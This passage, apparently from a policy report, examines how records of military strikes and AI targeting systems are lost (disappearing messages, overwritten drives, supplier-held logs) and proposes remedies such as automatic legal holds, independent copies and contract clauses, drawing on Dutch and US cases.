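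A message set to delete after one week can disappear well before the 20-day federal deadline for copying it to an official account. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken department policy by using his personal phone and Signal for this information, and that he and his office had not kept the conversation as the law required. Investigators could get only part of the conversation from the Pentagon, so they relied on the transcript published by The Atlantic. Hegseth declined an interview but sent a written statement.

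The public learned that officials were using disappearing messages to discuss an attack only because one of them had added a journalist to the chat by mistake. Courts could do little about messages the app had already erased, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered steps only to save those still at risk.

Similar messages could matter after an attack that used AI. Suppose an officer asks two colleagues in a private chat whether a targeting program's recommendation looks right, and one replies that the program has been wrong all week. If the officer approves the recommendation a minute later, the program's log would contain the approval but not the warning.

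### How the same losses could happen to machine records

| Cause of loss | Documented example | Equivalent for an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | Units in Iraq that apparently wrote no reports | A weapon that has no recorder |
| Routine overwrote it | The drives in Dutch F-16s | Sensor memory that keeps only the last few minutes; an update that replaces the old model |
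| Someone destroyed it on purpose | Hard drives in Iraq; the special forces server | A drone that wipes itself when it loses contact |
| Secrecy kept it from people | The wider Hawija video | Settings that would help an enemy fool the software |
| An ally held it | American drone footage of Hawija | A target that a partner's software proposed |
| A company held it | None of the five cases | A log on the supplier's server, or in a format only the supplier can read |

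Routine overwriting is probably the biggest danger to records, because it destroys them without anyone deciding to. A drone unit that followed the Dutch F-16 unit's instructions would save data only when a drone attacked. Investigators would then have no record of flights on which the software mistook a bus for a launcher and the operator stopped the attack. Such records might be the best evidence that the commander had reason to distrust the software before it killed someone.

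A software update can make an earlier decision impossible to reproduce unless the force keeps the old version. Old versions of an image classifier need little storage. A model with 25 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up about 100 megabytes. If engineers updated it every week for 20 years, all 1,040 versions would take up about 104 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Large language models need far more storage, and a supplier may refuse to hand over the weights at any price. The force would also have to keep the surrounding software and suitable hardware so that investigators could run the old versions.

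The Dutch archives inspectorate, the Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, reviewed 49 defence documents on handling information from military operations for its June 2026 report, *Missiearchivering*. The inspectorate reads the Dutch Archives Act as covering raw data and data from operational weapon systems, which removes some of the doubt about whether a machine's log is a record. However, one of the defence ministry's own instructions excluded data from the Act.

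The ministry's retention schedule requires it to keep information produced in carrying out missions for at least 20 years, but the inspectors found no instruction for preserving information held in tactical weapon systems. This information often stays with the individual services because the central archive cannot currently take it. The inspectors considered this the greatest of the risks created by poor handling.

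The ministry and the Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed also disagree about who is responsible for coalition records. In May 2026 the ministry argued that documents its troops make or receive for a coalition belong to the coalition, and that the minister is responsible only for reports sent through the national chain. The Inspectie considers the minister responsible for everything Dutch personnel make or receive. The disagreement affects most Dutch operations, since only 46 of the 680 deployments up to 2024 were purely national. If the ministry is right, a Dutch officer at a coalition headquarters could approve a target from an American program and leave no record in the Dutch archive.

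### Logs that belong to a supplier

No published general rule in the United States, Britain, Australia or the Netherlands appears to settle who owns the logs of military AI, so ownership usually depends on the contract. Congress's audit office reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to address data ownership and dependence on a single supplier in their AI contracts. Those instructions exempt national security systems, which would include most targeting software.

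Under the standard technical data clauses in American defence contracts, the government broadly gets unlimited rights to data from work that it paid for entirely, and narrower rights if the company developed the product with its own money. The clauses were not written with engagement logs in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether the logs are covered. Even if the government has the right to use the logs, the company normally has to deliver only the kinds of data listed in the contract. If an official forgets to list the logs, the government may have to pay for them later.

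An existing US defence contract clause on cyber incidents comes closer to what investigators need. It requires many contractors to preserve images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after reporting an incident, so that the Pentagon can ask for them. A similar clause for autonomous weapons could apply after every attack, but 90 days would be too short because allegations about civilian deaths can take years to reach investigators.

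Australia has a possible model for settling these questions before a company starts work. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, note that under Devitt and colleagues' method, contractors on riskier AI projects provide a legal and ethical assurance plan. Defence could require each plan to specify who keeps the logs, for how long and in what format. The method would need firmer rules first because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it does not specify a wider process to ensure people apply it consistently.

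Owning a file is of limited use if only the supplier's program can open it. Sorgdrager's commission had a similar problem in October 2022, when the ministry sent it a USB stick that was supposed to contain part of the mission archive. On the ministry's own laptops, the stick showed only strings of digits. Almost four months later, the commission received a DVD, which held fire instructions and order forms but nothing specific about the bombing. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring a documented format and a program that investigators can run without the supplier's help.

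A supplier also has a conflict of interest, because if its classifier caused the attack, the log may be the main evidence against it in a civil claim. The supplier should therefore never hold the only copy. The contract should also cover what happens to the log if the company is sold or goes bankrupt, since either could easily happen within 20 years.

### Remedies

A legal hold is an order to stop deleting anything relevant to a case. Lawyers usually issue one when they expect a dispute, which may be too late if a drone overwrites its memory on the next flight. A hold could instead start automatically after an incident, but only if someone recognises that an incident has occurred. If the Dutch had triggered holds only when after-action reports mentioned suspected civilian casualties, they would have preserved data from just one of more than 500 strikes, and not from the strike on Hawija.

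It would be safer to save the data from every attack and decide later what to delete. This need not take much storage. Dutch F-16s used weapons just over 2,100 times in the campaign against Islamic State. If each attack had produced as much data as the invented munition described earlier, 24 megabytes of events and 1.5 gigabytes of video, the total would have been about 3.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A force that fires thousands of drones a day would need far more storage, and might reasonably keep the video for a shorter time than the event data.

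Lodging a copy with an independent body would have helped most with the special forces server. Deleting the original achieves little if a prosecutor or national archive already holds a duplicate. A hash chain is a weaker safeguard because it can reveal that someone deleted an entry but cannot restore it. The main objection to a second copy is that it gives spies another place to steal from. Encryption reduces that risk, especially if the independent body holds the data and a different office holds the key. A court order could then bring the data and key together.

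A deposited copy still needs a good index. The Hawija video was in the ministry's central archive for the last two months of Sorgdrager's original inquiry, but the commission didn't know it was there. Nearly a year after American troops left Iraq, Central Command was still trying to index 47 terabytes of records. Each file should at least include the strike's date, place and engagement number, so that an archivist who has never heard of the strike can find the file.

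Penalties suit only some of these cases. They could deter an official who deletes data after the police have asked for it, or one who sets official messages to disappear. But American soldiers wiped their drives because superiors ordered them to, and the Dutch inquiry found nobody who had hidden the video on purpose. Financial pressure on organisations looks more promising. For example, a ministry could withhold part of a supplier's payment until an outside tester has retrieved and read a sample log.

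The Dutch defence ministry has promised better archiving and a database of weapon use, and has made its office for supporting outside inquiries more permanent. In its next phase, the inspectorate will examine how future missions keep their information and what state the old archives are in, according to the Ministerie van Defensie (2026). The inspectors want the ministry to carry out most of their recommendations within a year of their final report. One recommendation is to have fewer instructions, because staff had so many overlapping ones that it was unclear which to follow.
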